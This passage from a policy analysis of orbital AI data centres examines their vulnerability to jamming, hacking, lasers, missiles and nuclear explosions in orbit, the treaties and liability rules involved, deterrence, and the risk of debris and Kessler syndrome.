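Using many satellites would also limit the damage from an attack. If an operator spread its work over 100,000 satellites and an enemy destroyed 100 of them, it would lose 0.1% of its capacity. Yandex lost at least half of its data centres in four days because it had so few. To destroy 100 satellites, the enemy would also need 100 weapons that can reach orbit, and these cost far more than Shaheds.

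These advantages are real, but most customers can get the main one, being out of range of attack, more easily on the ground. A data centre in Ireland is also beyond the reach of Iranian drones, and a bank can rent space there today. Orbit has a clearer advantage for customers who cannot rely on cables or whose data comes from space.

### Computing for armed forces

Armed forces are the most obvious such customers. Suppose a reconnaissance satellite takes 100 gigabytes of pictures of the sea. Sending them down at one gigabit per second takes over 13 minutes, but a satellite in low orbit usually stays in view of one ground station for only about ten. If software in orbit finds the ships in the pictures, the satellite can send just their positions in a fraction of a second. A commander might then learn where the ships are before they have moved far.

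The University of Virginia's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* suggests that orbital data centres could also provide physically isolated computing for critical national security work. It says China is developing the Three-Body constellation as part of a broader military and intelligence strategy. This is plausible, but the same processors can help detect forest fires or warships, so the satellites themselves are weak evidence of how China intends to use them.

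The Pentagon was not yet a committed customer for orbital data centres in the spring of 2026. In Breaking Defense's *Despite ‘peak hype,’ orbital data centers for AI not yet ready* (2026), an expert summed up the defence market's view as "If they build it, we might come." But the US military already buys a lot from SpaceX, one of the likely builders. On 26 May, the Space Force gave SpaceX a $2.29 billion contract for the backbone of a military data network, according to *American military space closed around one company in seven days* (David, 2026). The network will use Starshield, SpaceX's satellite system for government customers.

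That contract is for moving data and doesn't make Starmind a military system. But Starmind would send its traffic through Starlink, which Ukraine's army already relies on, so an enemy might make little distinction between the two.

It is already hard to prove which data centres on the ground do military work, and it would be harder with 100,000 satellites. The law of war would protect the satellites that do no military work, but an attacker might be tempted to treat the whole constellation as one target.

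### The case that orbit is not safer

Satellites are easy to find. One at 650 km circles the Earth every 98 minutes, and anyone who has measured its orbit can predict where it will be tomorrow. Operators can change the orbit with thrusters, but radar soon finds the satellite again. A satellite's speed therefore does little to hide it, but it is no easier to find than a data centre on the ground, which doesn't move.

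A bigger difference is that the owner of a data centre in low orbit cannot move it out of range of the few countries that can destroy satellites. Ukraine's records were safe because they were in countries that Russia was not bombing, but a satellite in a near-polar orbit rises above the horizon of every country, including its owner's enemies, at least once a day.

The Lowy Institute's commentary points out that space is already contested and countries may try to jam, hack or dazzle each other's satellites in a crisis. It also warns that an attack on an orbital data centre could look like the start of a wider campaign against a country's satellites, including those it uses for communications or navigation. Debris from a destroyed satellite could threaten other countries' satellites for years, which could make an attacker hesitate, especially one with many satellites of its own. But an orbital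 data centre has no people on board, so some governments might find it easier to attack than a staffed one on the ground.

Parts of the system also stay on the ground. *The cloud is moving into orbit* lists ground stations, data centres on Earth, power systems and launch infrastructure among the things an orbital cloud depends on. Drones can reach ground stations, and losing a station would affect customers much as a cut cable does. Operators can reduce this risk fairly cheaply by building many stations in different countries, because a few dishes cost much less than a hall of AI chips.

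Launch sites are harder to duplicate, and an operator would need them permanently. If Starmind's satellites last five years, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year to keep a million working. It would lose a fifth of its computing in a year without launches. An enemy that could not reach the satellites might therefore attack the launch pads and wait. This would be slow, and the pads are in the United States, so few countries would risk it.

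Satellites that belong to one company may also share control centres and software. Someone who broke into those could affect thousands of satellites at once, however far apart they were. A cloud company on the ground has the same weakness, but its technicians can go into the building and restart the machines by hand.

Politics could cut off the service as well. On 3 September, SpaceX, Blue Origin, Starcloud and another American company withdrew from a French space summit. French officials blamed pressure from the Trump administration. The Lowy Institute suggests that the orbital cloud may end up divided between rival countries. A European ministry that moved its records to Starmind would avoid Russian drones but depend on an American company and the US government.

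The Lowy Institute's commentary recommends that operators publish their satellite numbers, orbits and dependence on ground stations. Publishing orbits helps others avoid collisions and reveals little that radar would not. Publishing which ground stations matter most is a worse idea, because it would give an attacker a list of targets.

### A tight cluster and a scattered constellation

Suncatcher and Starmind would differ greatly in how well they survived an attack. In Google's example for Suncatcher, 81 satellites share a space 2 km wide. Seen from directly below, the group would span about a third of the width of the full Moon, so anything that interferes with one satellite from below could easily affect the rest.

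Fragments are a danger too. If a satellite breaks into n pieces that fly off evenly in all directions, the average number that hit a neighbour is about

n × A / (4πd²)

where A is the area the neighbour presents and d is its distance. Suppose there are 1,000 damaging pieces, and a neighbour 150 metres away presents 100 square metres. It would then take 0.35 hits on average. Google's central satellite has eight close neighbours, so together they would take about three hits within seconds. At a distance of 100 km, the average for one satellite would be more than 400,000 times lower. Later collisions could still threaten a scattered constellation, because the pieces keep circling the Earth.

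One successful attack could therefore disable most of a cluster, as it could a data centre on the ground. An operator could limit the loss by flying many clusters far apart, as it could by building several sites on Earth. With 50 equal clusters, losing one would remove 2% of the computing capacity.

To disable a scattered constellation, an enemy would have to destroy thousands of satellites one at a time or use something that affects a whole region of space, such as a nuclear explosion. The satellites' other shared weaknesses are their software, ground stations and launch sites.

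A scattered constellation is safer than a tight cluster but less useful for training AI, which needs the fast links between satellites that Google wants from its cluster. Forethought expects slow links to limit orbital data centres mostly to running trained models, at least at first. A scattered constellation suits that work because each satellite can answer a question on its own. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes using both layouts, with scattered satellites serving nearby users and passing on their requests, and tight formations doing the heavy computing.

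According to Google's figures, a single laser link could carry close to 10 terabits per second over distances of up to about 300 km. Satellites have to fly within about a kilometre of each other only if the operator wants several parallel beams, which could multiply the capacity by up to 16. A company worried about attacks could therefore fly its satellites tens of kilometres apart and accept slower links. Training would take longer, but the break-up of one satellite would be much less likely to destroy its neighbours immediately.

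## Weapons that can reach a satellite, and what restrains their use

Several countries have weapons that can reach low Earth orbit, though Shahed drones cannot. On 26 October 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) published *Challenges to Security in Space*, an unclassified report on Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean threats to satellites. According to *DIA’s Challenges to Security in Space 2026* (Karabashian, 2026), the agency arranges the weapons on a scale from jamming, which does no lasting harm, to missiles and nuclear explosions. The scale is a sensible way to sort the weapons, although Karabashian's company wants to sell satellites for much lower orbits and so benefits if the usual orbits look dangerous.

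The DIA report is about America's rivals. A Chinese military commentator compared the report to a thief crying "stop thief", according to *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The complaint has some basis, because six weeks earlier US Air Force Secretary Troy Meink had confirmed for the first time that the United States has weapons in orbit, according to CBS News' *U.S. confirms for the first time that it has deployed weapons*.

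### Jamming and hacking

A jammer drowns out a radio signal by sending a stronger one on the same frequency. Jamming leaves no debris, and service returns when it stops. If a Dubai bank ran its app on SpaceX's planned Starmind satellites, a jammer near Dubai might cut off the bank's customers without stopping the servers in orbit or disrupting service in other countries.

Many armed forces have jammers. Russia and Iran have used jamming and false signals on a large scale, according to *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, a discussion hosted by the American think tank CSIS. Chinese forces regularly practise jamming satellites, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*.

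Hacking can do more lasting damage. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers broke into the network of the satellite internet company Viasat and disabled tens of thousands of modems, which cut off a German company's remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. The satellite was unharmed, but many customers needed new modems. Hackers who took control of a satellite itself could permanently disable it, leaving one large dead object in orbit.

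More than 60 hacking groups reportedly became active after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, according to Kratos, which sells ground systems for satellites. It is unclear how many of them could break into a well-defended satellite network.

### Lasers and microwaves

A weak laser can dazzle a satellite's camera, which recovers when the beam moves away. A stronger one can burn out the sensor permanently. The Space Force believes that China has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage sensors, and that by the late 2020s it could have some powerful enough to damage a satellite's structure. Dazzling would matter less to an orbital data centre than to a spy satellite, whose purpose is to take pictures.

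High-power microwaves disrupt or burn out electronics. In March 2026 Ron Lerch, a senior intelligence adviser in the Space Force, described a Chinese research paper on a ground-based microwave weapon for use against satellites. He found it hard to imagine a commercial use for the technology (Werner, 2026, *Space Force officer shares intelligence on threats to space systems*).

Neither weapon normally breaks a satellite apart, so the only debris is the dead satellite. An attack may also be hard to prove, because satellites sometimes fail on their own and the owner cannot send a technician to find out why.

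The US Defense Intelligence Agency expects that China could have directed-energy weapons on satellites by the end of the decade, as Altman (2026) reported in *U.S. Intel Warns China's Space-Based Directed Energy Weapons Could Soon Threaten Satellites*. The atmosphere weakens the beam of a weapon on the ground, and each satellite in low orbit stays in view for only about ten minutes at a time. A weapon in orbit would avoid both limits. But this is a forecast, and a first test would still leave China far from having a working fleet.

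### Missiles fired from the ground

The United States, Russia, China and India have shown that they can destroy a satellite in low orbit with a missile fired from Earth. The missile needs no explosive because, if it hits the satellite at 7.5 km per second, each kilogram carries as much energy as nearly 7 kilograms of TNT. The damage is permanent, and the collision can create thousands of fragments.

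China may be able to reach higher orbits too. The Space Force says China launched an object in 2013 that climbed to 30,000 km, though hitting a satellite at that height would be harder than getting there.

### Satellites that approach others

A satellite can also attack another by flying close to it and jamming it, pushing it into a different orbit or firing something at it. The damage can be temporary or permanent, and may or may not create debris. The United States, Russia and China have all flown satellites that can manoeuvre close to others.

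The same skills have peaceful uses. In 2020 the American company Northrop Grumman demonstrated a similar ability, and in 2022 a Chinese satellite towed a dead navigation satellite out of the way. If companies ever repair data centres in orbit, they will need spacecraft like these, which a government could mistake for weapons.

In October 2026 a Russian military satellite, Kosmos-2612, approached ICEYE-X36, a radar satellite registered in the United States. ICEYE, a company founded in Finland, supplies satellite intelligence to Ukraine's armed forces, although it is unclear whether they use this satellite. The two satellites were more than 300 km apart on 15 October and about 5 km apart a day later, according to Novelly (2026), in *Russia nears U.S. satellite, raising alarm about intent*.

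Reports differ on how close Kosmos-2612 eventually came to the Iceye satellite. Aviation Week's *Russian Satellite Maneuvers In Close Proximity of Iceye Satellite* puts the distance at under a kilometre. The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft* (2026) gives a figure of 26 metres, taken from a tracking website. That is probably too precise, because errors in public tracking data are usually much larger. The same website put the satellites' relative speed at zero, which suggests that Kosmos-2612 was keeping pace with the Iceye satellite rather than passing it.

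The United States complained at the UN that Russia had moved the satellite "dangerously" close, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘The West can’t stop me’*. Aaron Brynildson, a professor of space law, told Novelly that there is no strict legal limit on how close satellites may get, although countries generally stay about 10 km apart. Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026) therefore seems to go too far in calling the approach a likely serious violation of international law.

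### China's weapon test in October 2026

Later that month China reportedly fired a weapon from a satellite. Reuters broke the story on 1 December, citing unnamed sources. One said the weapon could attack another satellite with a missile or other projectile, and two said the test had left no dangerous debris (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*).

Three days later Reuters reported that the target had been a missile launched from Earth. The story, carried by The Straits Times as *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), identified the satellite as Shiyan-33, which is about the size of an SUV. China had launched it in March for what state media called experiments on the space environment.

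On 5 December Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, confirmed that China had used a weapon from space. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *China Tested a Space-Based Weapon* (2026), reported that the weapon had intercepted a missile, but Reuters could not establish whether it hit anything. Paparo also said that China had launched something from the surface to obscure the test. Altman (2026) points out in *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* that the missile may therefore have been a disguise rather than a target.

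*This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that photographs of Shiyan-33 taken from other satellites show steerable thrusters but no obvious launcher. The public evidence for the interceptor test therefore comes mainly from American officials, who also want money for their own orbital interceptors. Still, an admiral confirmed the test on the record, and China's defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions, so it probably happened in some form.

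American officials think the same weapon could attack satellites. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, told Reuters that a country would need "thousands and thousands of interceptors" to threaten any place on Earth. It would need fewer to threaten one satellite, because it could wait until the satellite came near, but it would still need thousands to destroy thousands of satellites.

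### A nuclear explosion in orbit

A nuclear weapon is the only one of these that could disable thousands of satellites at once. There is no air in space to carry a blast wave, so most of the damage comes from radiation. The initial burst of radiation harms only the satellites in direct view of the explosion, because the Earth shields the rest. But the explosion also releases fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field traps. They spread around the planet, and every satellite that passes through them absorbs some radiation.

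In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 km above the Pacific, and about a third of the couple of dozen satellites then in low orbit failed. Today there are more than 13,000, and Dockrill's article, cited earlier, gives a possible loss of 99%. The DIA mentions the loss or degradation of "thousands" (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*).

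Google's AI chips, for example, withstood almost 15 years' worth of normal orbital radiation before their memory began to malfunction. If an explosion hypothetically made the radiation 100 times stronger, they would absorb that dose in about eight weeks. The real increase would depend on the bomb and the orbit. The damage would be permanent, and the dead satellites could no longer steer away from collisions.

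Any country with a nuclear warhead and a large enough missile could probably detonate the warhead in space. Russia may be preparing to keep one in orbit. German public media, citing intelligence sources, reported in November that Russia might launch a nuclear-armed satellite by the end of 2026 (Höller, 2026, *Russia may launch nuke-laden satellite by year's end, German report warns*).

*Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) describes reports suggesting that Russia built the weapon, which they call Sputnik-S, and has stored it near Moscow for several years. Russia's embassy in Berlin called this propaganda. The DIA concluded in 2024 that Russia was developing such a satellite, so that part is well supported. The deployment date is less certain, because a weapon stored for years may well remain in storage.

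### Russia's threats against commercial satellites

In October 2022 a Russian diplomat, Konstantin Vorontsov, told a UN committee that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become "a legitimate target for retaliation". Russia has kept to that position. According to Karabashian's summary of the DIA report, it has designated American commercial satellites and their ground terminals as legitimate military targets, and it jams networks that support Ukraine.

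Russia could make the same argument about Starmind because of its link to Starlink. The argument alone would not make an attack lawful, because the ordinary rules on targets also apply in space. In the four years since Vorontsov's speech, Russia has jammed and approached commercial satellites, but there is no public evidence that it has destroyed one.

### The cost of attacking a constellation

One reason may be that shooting down single satellites is a poor bargain. An attacker that wants to destroy a fraction f of a constellation of N satellites, with missiles that cost M each and succeed with probability p, has to spend about

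f × N × M / p

The American SM-3, a missile that has destroyed a satellite, costs roughly $10 million to $30 million, depending on the version. At $10 million per missile and an 80% hit rate, destroying 10% of a constellation of 100,000 satellites would cost $125 billion and take 12,500 missiles, far more than any country is likely to have.

Each dollar the attacker spent would destroy about 50 cents' worth of satellites. In the earlier example of an attack on a $25 billion ground facility, each dollar spent on drones destroyed $500 worth of property. The satellite estimate starts from the price of the UAE campus, where 100 kilowatts of AI computing costs about $3 million, and assumes that building it for space and launching it would double that. At $6 million each, 10,000 satellites would cost $60 billion.

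The owner would also be replacing satellites as they wore out. If each lasts five years, a constellation of 100,000 needs about 55 new ones a day, so an enemy that shot down one a day would increase the number of replacements by less than 2%.

Governments sometimes accept a bad bargain for a military purpose, such as cutting off one country during an invasion. Destroying the satellites above that country would cut it off only briefly, because others would move into their place within minutes, whereas a jammer can stay where it is needed.

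An attacker does more damage for the money against a tight cluster. If the break-up of one satellite also ruined three neighbours, as in the earlier example based on Google's design, the owner would lose $24 million at $6 million per satellite, nearly twice the $12.5 million the attacker spends per hit. If the fragments eventually disabled all 81 satellites, the loss would be almost $500 million.

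The Soviet Union built conventional anti-satellite weapons to threaten a small number of American early-warning satellites, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026). Attackers now face a harder problem. Armed forces have spread their work over many satellites, partly to complicate an enemy's choice of targets, the defence news site TWZ reported.

This pushes attackers towards weapons whose cost doesn't rise with the number of satellites. If a microwave weapon cost $500 million to build and almost nothing to fire, it would be cheaper than missiles once it had disabled 40 satellites. Defense Daily's *Directed Energy Systems, Stealth Satellites Areas Of Concern In Chinese Roadmap* reports that the Chinese military and Chinese researchers have discussed using microwaves to disable large constellations more cheaply than missiles could. Attacks on a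 constellation's shared software or ground stations could also cost far less than missiles.

A constellation's size therefore protects it well against missiles but poorly against almost everything else. A nuclear detonation would also disable the satellites of the attacker and of countries outside the war, even though it looks efficient by this calculation.

### What the Outer Space Treaty prohibits

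The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined, prohibits putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Russia would break the treaty by putting Sputnik-S in orbit with a nuclear warhead on board, even if the warhead never exploded. Russia also belongs to a 1963 treaty that bans nuclear explosions in space, but China does not.

The treaty allows conventional weapons in orbit, so Shiyan-33 and the American weapons don't break it just by being there. It has no system for inspecting satellites, and a satellite with a nuclear warhead may look much like one without. A country can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

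In April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted for it and China abstained. Russia argued that the text should have covered all weapons in space.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires countries to act with "due regard" for each other's interests, and to consult first if they expect an activity to interfere harmfully with others' activities. That gives other countries a good argument against an attack that scatters debris, and a weaker one against Kosmos-2612's approach. But the treaty doesn't define due regard or name anyone to enforce it.

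### Private operators and liability for damage

Most of the satellites at risk belong to companies. Starlink alone made up about 60% of all active satellites by 2024, according to Privacy International's *The new space race is already a war race*. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise it. If a Starmind satellite damaged a Chinese one, the United States could not deny responsibility on the grounds that the satellite belonged to SpaceX.

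The country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. If Kenya's government stored its records on Starmind, the machine holding them would be under American jurisdiction. In *The sovereignty question of orbital data centres*, an article for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) warns that orbital data centres could weaken developing countries' control over their data.

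Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a country that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if the country was not at fault. If the satellite damages another satellite, the country pays only if it or the people it answers for were at fault. Destroying a satellite on purpose would probably count as fault, but the victim would still have to prove that a particular fragment came from that attack. This would be hard because a fragment the size of a marble can disable a satellite, and radar generally cannot track anything so small.

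Only governments can claim under the convention, so SpaceX would have to persuade the US government to claim on its behalf. If the two governments cannot agree, a commission can decide the claim, but its decision is binding only if both agreed to that beforehand. The best-known payment followed the crash of a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite in northern Canada in 1978, when the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, half of what Canada had asked for. A payment of that size is unlikely to deter a government willing to attack another country's satellites.

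### Pledges against destructive missile tests

In April 2022, five months after a Russian missile test scattered debris, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles fired from the ground. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted by 155 to 9 to call on every country to make the same promise. More than 30 other countries have made it since the United States did.

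Russia and China voted against and India abstained, so three of the four countries that have demonstrated these missiles did not join the pledge. It applies only to tests, not use in war, and does not cover lasers, jammers or weapons fired from satellites. China's October test would not have broken the pledge even if China had joined, because the weapon came from orbit and reportedly left no dangerous debris.

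The pledge may still help. Its members give up little, since they can aim test missiles at an empty point in space, and it makes a new debris-producing test more embarrassing for countries outside it. But it does little to protect an orbital data centre in wartime.

### Whether shared dependence on orbit deters an attack

A more hopeful argument is that every major power needs low orbit, so none will want to ruin it. The argument can be written as a sum. Let B be what the attacker gains, L the total loss to the world from the debris or radiation, a the share of L that falls on the attacker, q the chance of retaliation and R its cost. An attack is worthwhile only if

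B > aL + qR

Suppose the total damage from an attack, L, is $500 billion and the attacker's gain, B, is $20 billion. A country that bears 10% of the damage loses $50 billion, so it has no reason to attack even if nobody retaliates. A country that bears 1% loses only $5 billion, so the expected cost of retaliation must exceed $15 billion to deter it. These amounts are invented, but countries do depend on space unequally. The United States relies on it the most and has by far the most satellites, according to RNT Foundation's *ASATs, debris, EW… Global Counter-space Report* (2026).

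Dependence on satellites has restrained the United States to some extent. Meink said in December that the country and its allies had held back from developing space weapons because a serious conflict in space could do so much economic and military harm. But Meink added that continuing to hold back had become irresponsible because others were testing such weapons.

China is becoming more dependent on satellites. The number it has in orbit has grown by 560% since 2015, according to *The Arsenal of Democracy*, and its computing satellites add to what it could lose. This gives China a reason to prefer weapons that leave no debris. Its work on lasers and microwaves is consistent with that preference, but cost would explain it just as well.

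The argument for restraint is weaker for Russia, which has far fewer satellites and no equivalent of Starlink. In 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Russia wanted to deter Western countries from relying on space, and to be able to disrupt or destroy satellites if deterrence failed, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Defense Intelligence Agency assesses Russia's counterspace developments*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says Russian planners see the destruction of American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war. By then, the future of low orbit would hardly matter to them. Short of nuclear war, Russia has to consider China, its most important partner, which would lose many satellites in a nuclear explosion in orbit.

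North Korea is the hardest country to deter. It has nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, and because it has almost nothing in orbit, only the threat of retaliation is likely to restrain it. Iran also has little to lose in space, but it has not shown that it can destroy a satellite.

Fear of retaliation seems to explain Russia's restraint towards the radar satellite ICEYE-X36 better than dependence on its own satellites does. Georgy Trishkin, a space commentator, told The Insider that a direct attack was unlikely because the United States would treat it as aggression. Concern for its own satellites would not have stopped Russia, because it could have disabled one satellite without making low orbit unusable.

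Neither kind of deterrence works well against the weapons that suit an attack on a large constellation. Jamming and hacking create no debris, so they don't endanger the attacker's own satellites. A hacker or a laser operator may also hope that nobody can prove who did it, which lowers q. The owner of an orbital data centre should therefore expect jamming and intrusions even from countries that would never fire a missile at it.

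## How much of space the debris from an attack could make unusable

In October 2026, experts told Bloomberg that attacks on AI data centres in orbit could create debris that makes crucial areas of space unusable. The same month, *Space is getting crowded. Here's the latest satellite report* (Whitt, 2026) described a similar warning from the European Space Agency about accidental collisions.

The danger of debris comes mainly from attacks with missiles and other projectiles, because jamming and hacking leave a satellite in one piece. It depends on how many satellites the attacks break up and, above all, on how high those satellites orbit.

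### How a satellite breaks up

Researchers usually estimate debris with NASA's standard breakup model. NASA based it on past explosions and collisions in orbit and on experiments on the ground, according to *Threat Level Estimation From Possible Break-Up Events In LEO* (2024). The result of a collision depends on the energy of the impact divided by the mass of the satellite:

m × v² / 2M

Here m is the mass of the projectile, v is its speed relative to the satellite, and M is the mass of the satellite. The whole satellite shatters if the impact energy exceeds about 40 joules per gram of the satellite's mass. Below that, the projectile only makes a crater or a hole.

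Objects in low orbit typically collide at about 10 km per second, according to *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025). This is faster than either object's own speed because their orbits usually cross at an angle. At 10 km per second, a 1.6-kilogram object, such as a solid aluminium ball about 10 cm across, has enough energy to shatter a two-tonne satellite.

The number of fragments longer than L metres is

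N = 0.1 × M^0.75 × L^−1.71

where M is now the total mass that breaks up, in kilograms. If an orbital data centre satellite weighs 2,000 kg, the formula gives about 1,500 pieces over 10 cm and nearly 80,000 over 1 cm. A 100-gram projectile would do far less damage. Its impact would be well below the threshold, and the model would give only about 30 pieces over 10 cm. Researchers still use the same threshold and formula, for example in *Assessing Collision Probability in Low-Thrust Deorbit* (2026).

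Radar can reliably track objects in low orbit only down to about ten centimetres. But a one-centimetre fragment can disable a satellite or make it explode, and even a millimetre-sized one can damage its equipment, according to *The Role of NewSpace in Furthering Canadian Astronomy* (2019). For every piece that operators can track, about 50 others could disable a satellite, and operators mostly cannot see them.

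### What past missile tests left behind

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, at about 860 km. The satellite weighed less than a tonne, so the formula gives fewer than 1,000 pieces over 10 cm, but trackers eventually catalogued more than 3,000. In November 2021 Russia destroyed Kosmos-1408, a dead satellite of roughly two tonnes, at about 480 km. The United States counted more than 1,500 trackable pieces, almost exactly what the formula gives.

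India tried to limit the debris from its March 2019 anti-satellite test by targeting a 740 kg satellite only 283 km up. Even so, 57 tracked pieces were still in orbit more than four months later, according to *Investigating the risks of debris-generating ASAT tests in the presence of megaconstellations* (Thiele and Boley, 2021). Ten of them had orbits that rose above 1,000 km, and some reached 1,730 km.

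Pieces can climb so high because the break-up pushes them in all directions. In NASA's model, the break-up typically changes the velocity of a fragment with a square metre of surface for every 10 kg by about 100 metres per second. A forward push of that size raises the far side of the fragment's orbit by around 350 km. The fragment still returns to the height of the break-up on every orbit. Most of the Indian debris came down quickly because the air at that height, 283 km, is relatively thick.

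The formula's prediction for the Chinese test was too low by a factor of more than three, so its results are only rough estimates. It also does not conserve mass, so Thiele and Boley had to reduce the number of fragments repeatedly until the fragments' total mass was no more than that of the satellite and interceptor combined.

A more important weakness for orbital data centres is that the formula uses only mass, though much of such a satellite would be thin solar panels and radiators. A projectile that went through the edge of a panel might leave the rest intact, even if it had enough energy to shatter the whole satellite. A missile that hit the main body could produce the full 1,500 pieces.

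### How long debris stays up

Debris in low orbit loses height because there is still a trace of air there. The rate of descent is

ρ × C × (A/m) × √(GM × r)

where ρ is the density of the air, C the drag coefficient (Thiele and Boley use 2.2), A/m the object's area divided by its mass, GM the Earth's gravitational constant from the formula for orbital speed, and r the distance from the centre of the Earth. At 550 km, an object with one square metre for every 100 kg loses about 30 metres a day. It falls faster as it reaches thicker air.

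The table gives rough lifetimes calculated this way from average air densities. A compact object in the table has one square metre of area for every 100 kg, and a light object has one for every 10 kg.

| Height | Compact object | Light object | Orbital data centres planned there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 5 months | 2 weeks | None in the SpaceX or Google plans |
| 550 km | 5 years | 6 months | Starmind's two lowest height bands |
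| 650 km | 25 years | 2–3 years | Google's Project Suncatcher |
| 850 km | 300 years | 30 years | Starmind's higher bands, if SpaceX submits a final disposal plan |
| 1,200 km | Thousands of years | Hundreds of years | Part of SpaceX's original request, above the heights approved so far |

Actual lifetimes vary a lot. When the Sun is active, it heats and expands the upper atmosphere, which can make the air at a given height ten or more times denser. An intact satellite with large solar panels behaves more like the light objects, so an orbital data centre that failed at 650 km might come down within a few years. The heavy, compact pieces of a shattered one would take much longer.

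These estimates fit past events fairly well. ESA (2026) attributes a spike in re-entering debris in 2022 to Russia's test in November 2021. By contrast, 1,390 pieces from a 2009 collision between two satellites at about 770 km were still in the catalogue ten years later.

Operators can limit debris by bringing old satellites down, and ESA now requires its own to leave low orbit within five years of finishing their work. But of the satellites over a tonne that have ended their missions since 2020, only 57% are due to come down within 25 years. Disposal plans also work only if the satellite stays in one piece. If a missile shattered a Starmind satellite at 850 km, SpaceX would have no practical way to remove the fragments.

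### Kessler syndrome from 1978 to current models

In 1978 the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais described how collisions could feed on themselves. The number of collisions per second among similar objects in a region is roughly

½ × n² × A × v × V

where n is the number of objects per cubic kilometre, A the area in which two of them collide, v their relative speed and V the volume of the region. The number is squared because every added satellite is both a new target and a new projectile. If a region holds twice as many satellites, it will have four times as many collisions, unless the operators steer them out of each other's way.

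Every collision makes fragments, which can cause more collisions. If fragments appear faster than atmospheric drag removes them, the amount of debris keeps growing even without new launches, a chain reaction called Kessler syndrome.

Kessler expected the first collision between 1989 and 1997, according to *Concerns about ground based astronomical observations* (2020). He was right if we count the 1996 collision in which a piece of an old rocket snapped the boom of Cerise, a small French satellite. The first collision between two intact satellites came in 2009, when a working Iridium communications satellite hit Kosmos-2251, a dead Russian one.

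ESA has modelled space debris over the 200 years from January 2025, running each scenario 100 times. Even if launches had stopped after 2025, the amount of debris would keep growing because objects already in orbit would continue to collide. ESA expects that current behaviour, if it continues, could lead to a cascade of collisions "over the next centuries". The timing depends on assumptions about future launches and disposal, and ESA plans to update the results.

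Research that Thiele and colleagues cite suggests that orbits above 600 to 800 km have already passed the point at which the amount of debris grows by itself in the long run. The orbit of Starlink's main group of satellites, at about 550 km, may have passed it too. Satellites there still work normally because a cascade of collisions takes decades or centuries to develop. An attack might therefore speed up this cascade, known as Kessler syndrome, rather than start it.

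Some older estimates are more alarming. *Building Small-Satellites to Live Through the Kessler Effect* (2019) cites a finding that one collision would increase the flow of debris past the rest of a constellation ninefold. The increase must depend heavily on the height and number of the satellites, so it is hard to generalise from this figure. Iridium kept its network running after losing a satellite in the 2009 collision.

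### How crowded low orbit already is

Whitt puts the number of tracked objects in low orbit in October 2026 at more than 31,000, including over 15,800 working satellites. More than 10,000 of those satellites are Starlinks. According to ESA (2025), working satellites are now about as densely packed as debris in some altitude bands.

Thiele and colleagues proposed the CRASH Clock, short for "Collision Realization And Significant Harm", because counting objects does not show how much the satellites depend on manoeuvring. It estimates how long it would take, on average, for two tracked objects to come close enough to collide if every satellite suddenly stopped manoeuvring.

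The clock stood at 164 days in January 2018. It fell to 26 days by the start of 2022, according to the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page, and to 5.5 days by June 2025. On 4 May 2026 it was at 2.5 days. The probability of at least one potential collision within t days is

1 − e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the value of the clock. With τ at 2.5 days, the probability is 33% within one day.

The equivalent figure for June 2025, 17%, applies to all of low orbit together. Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions—Now They Have Days* mistakenly applied it to the average satellite. If each satellite had a 17% chance every day, there would be more than a thousand potential collisions a day.

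The clock also depends on what counts as a potential collision. The standard version counts any pass within 10 metres, because satellites with long solar panels could touch at that distance. With a limit of 4.8 metres, based on the average size of satellites in large constellations, the June 2025 value rises from 5.5 days to 23. The downward trend is the same with either limit. Thiele and colleagues stress that the clock does not measure the start of Kessler syndrome.

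The measure is still useful for thinking about attacks, because hackers could create debris without firing anything, by stopping satellites from steering. If every satellite had stopped manoeuvring for a week in June 2025, the chance of a potential collision would have been about 72% on the standard version of the measure and 26% on the stricter one.

Large orbital data centres would make steering much more important. Suppose SpaceX had 100,000 Starmind satellites, each 70 metres long, at altitudes between 500 and 600 km. Thiele and colleagues estimate that two long, thin objects at random angles collide if their centres pass within about 0.3 times their length, or 21 metres for these satellites. If all 100,000 lost control and drifted into random positions, the collision formula gives a potential collision about every 15 minutes. This is a worst case, since the satellites would take time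 to drift out of their planned positions.

Satellite operators already manoeuvre often to avoid collisions. Pultarova (2026) reported in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* that Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 such manoeuvres in a year, or nearly one a week for each satellite. The number has risen partly because SpaceX has lowered the collision risk at which it moves a satellite.

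### Satellites less than 200 metres apart

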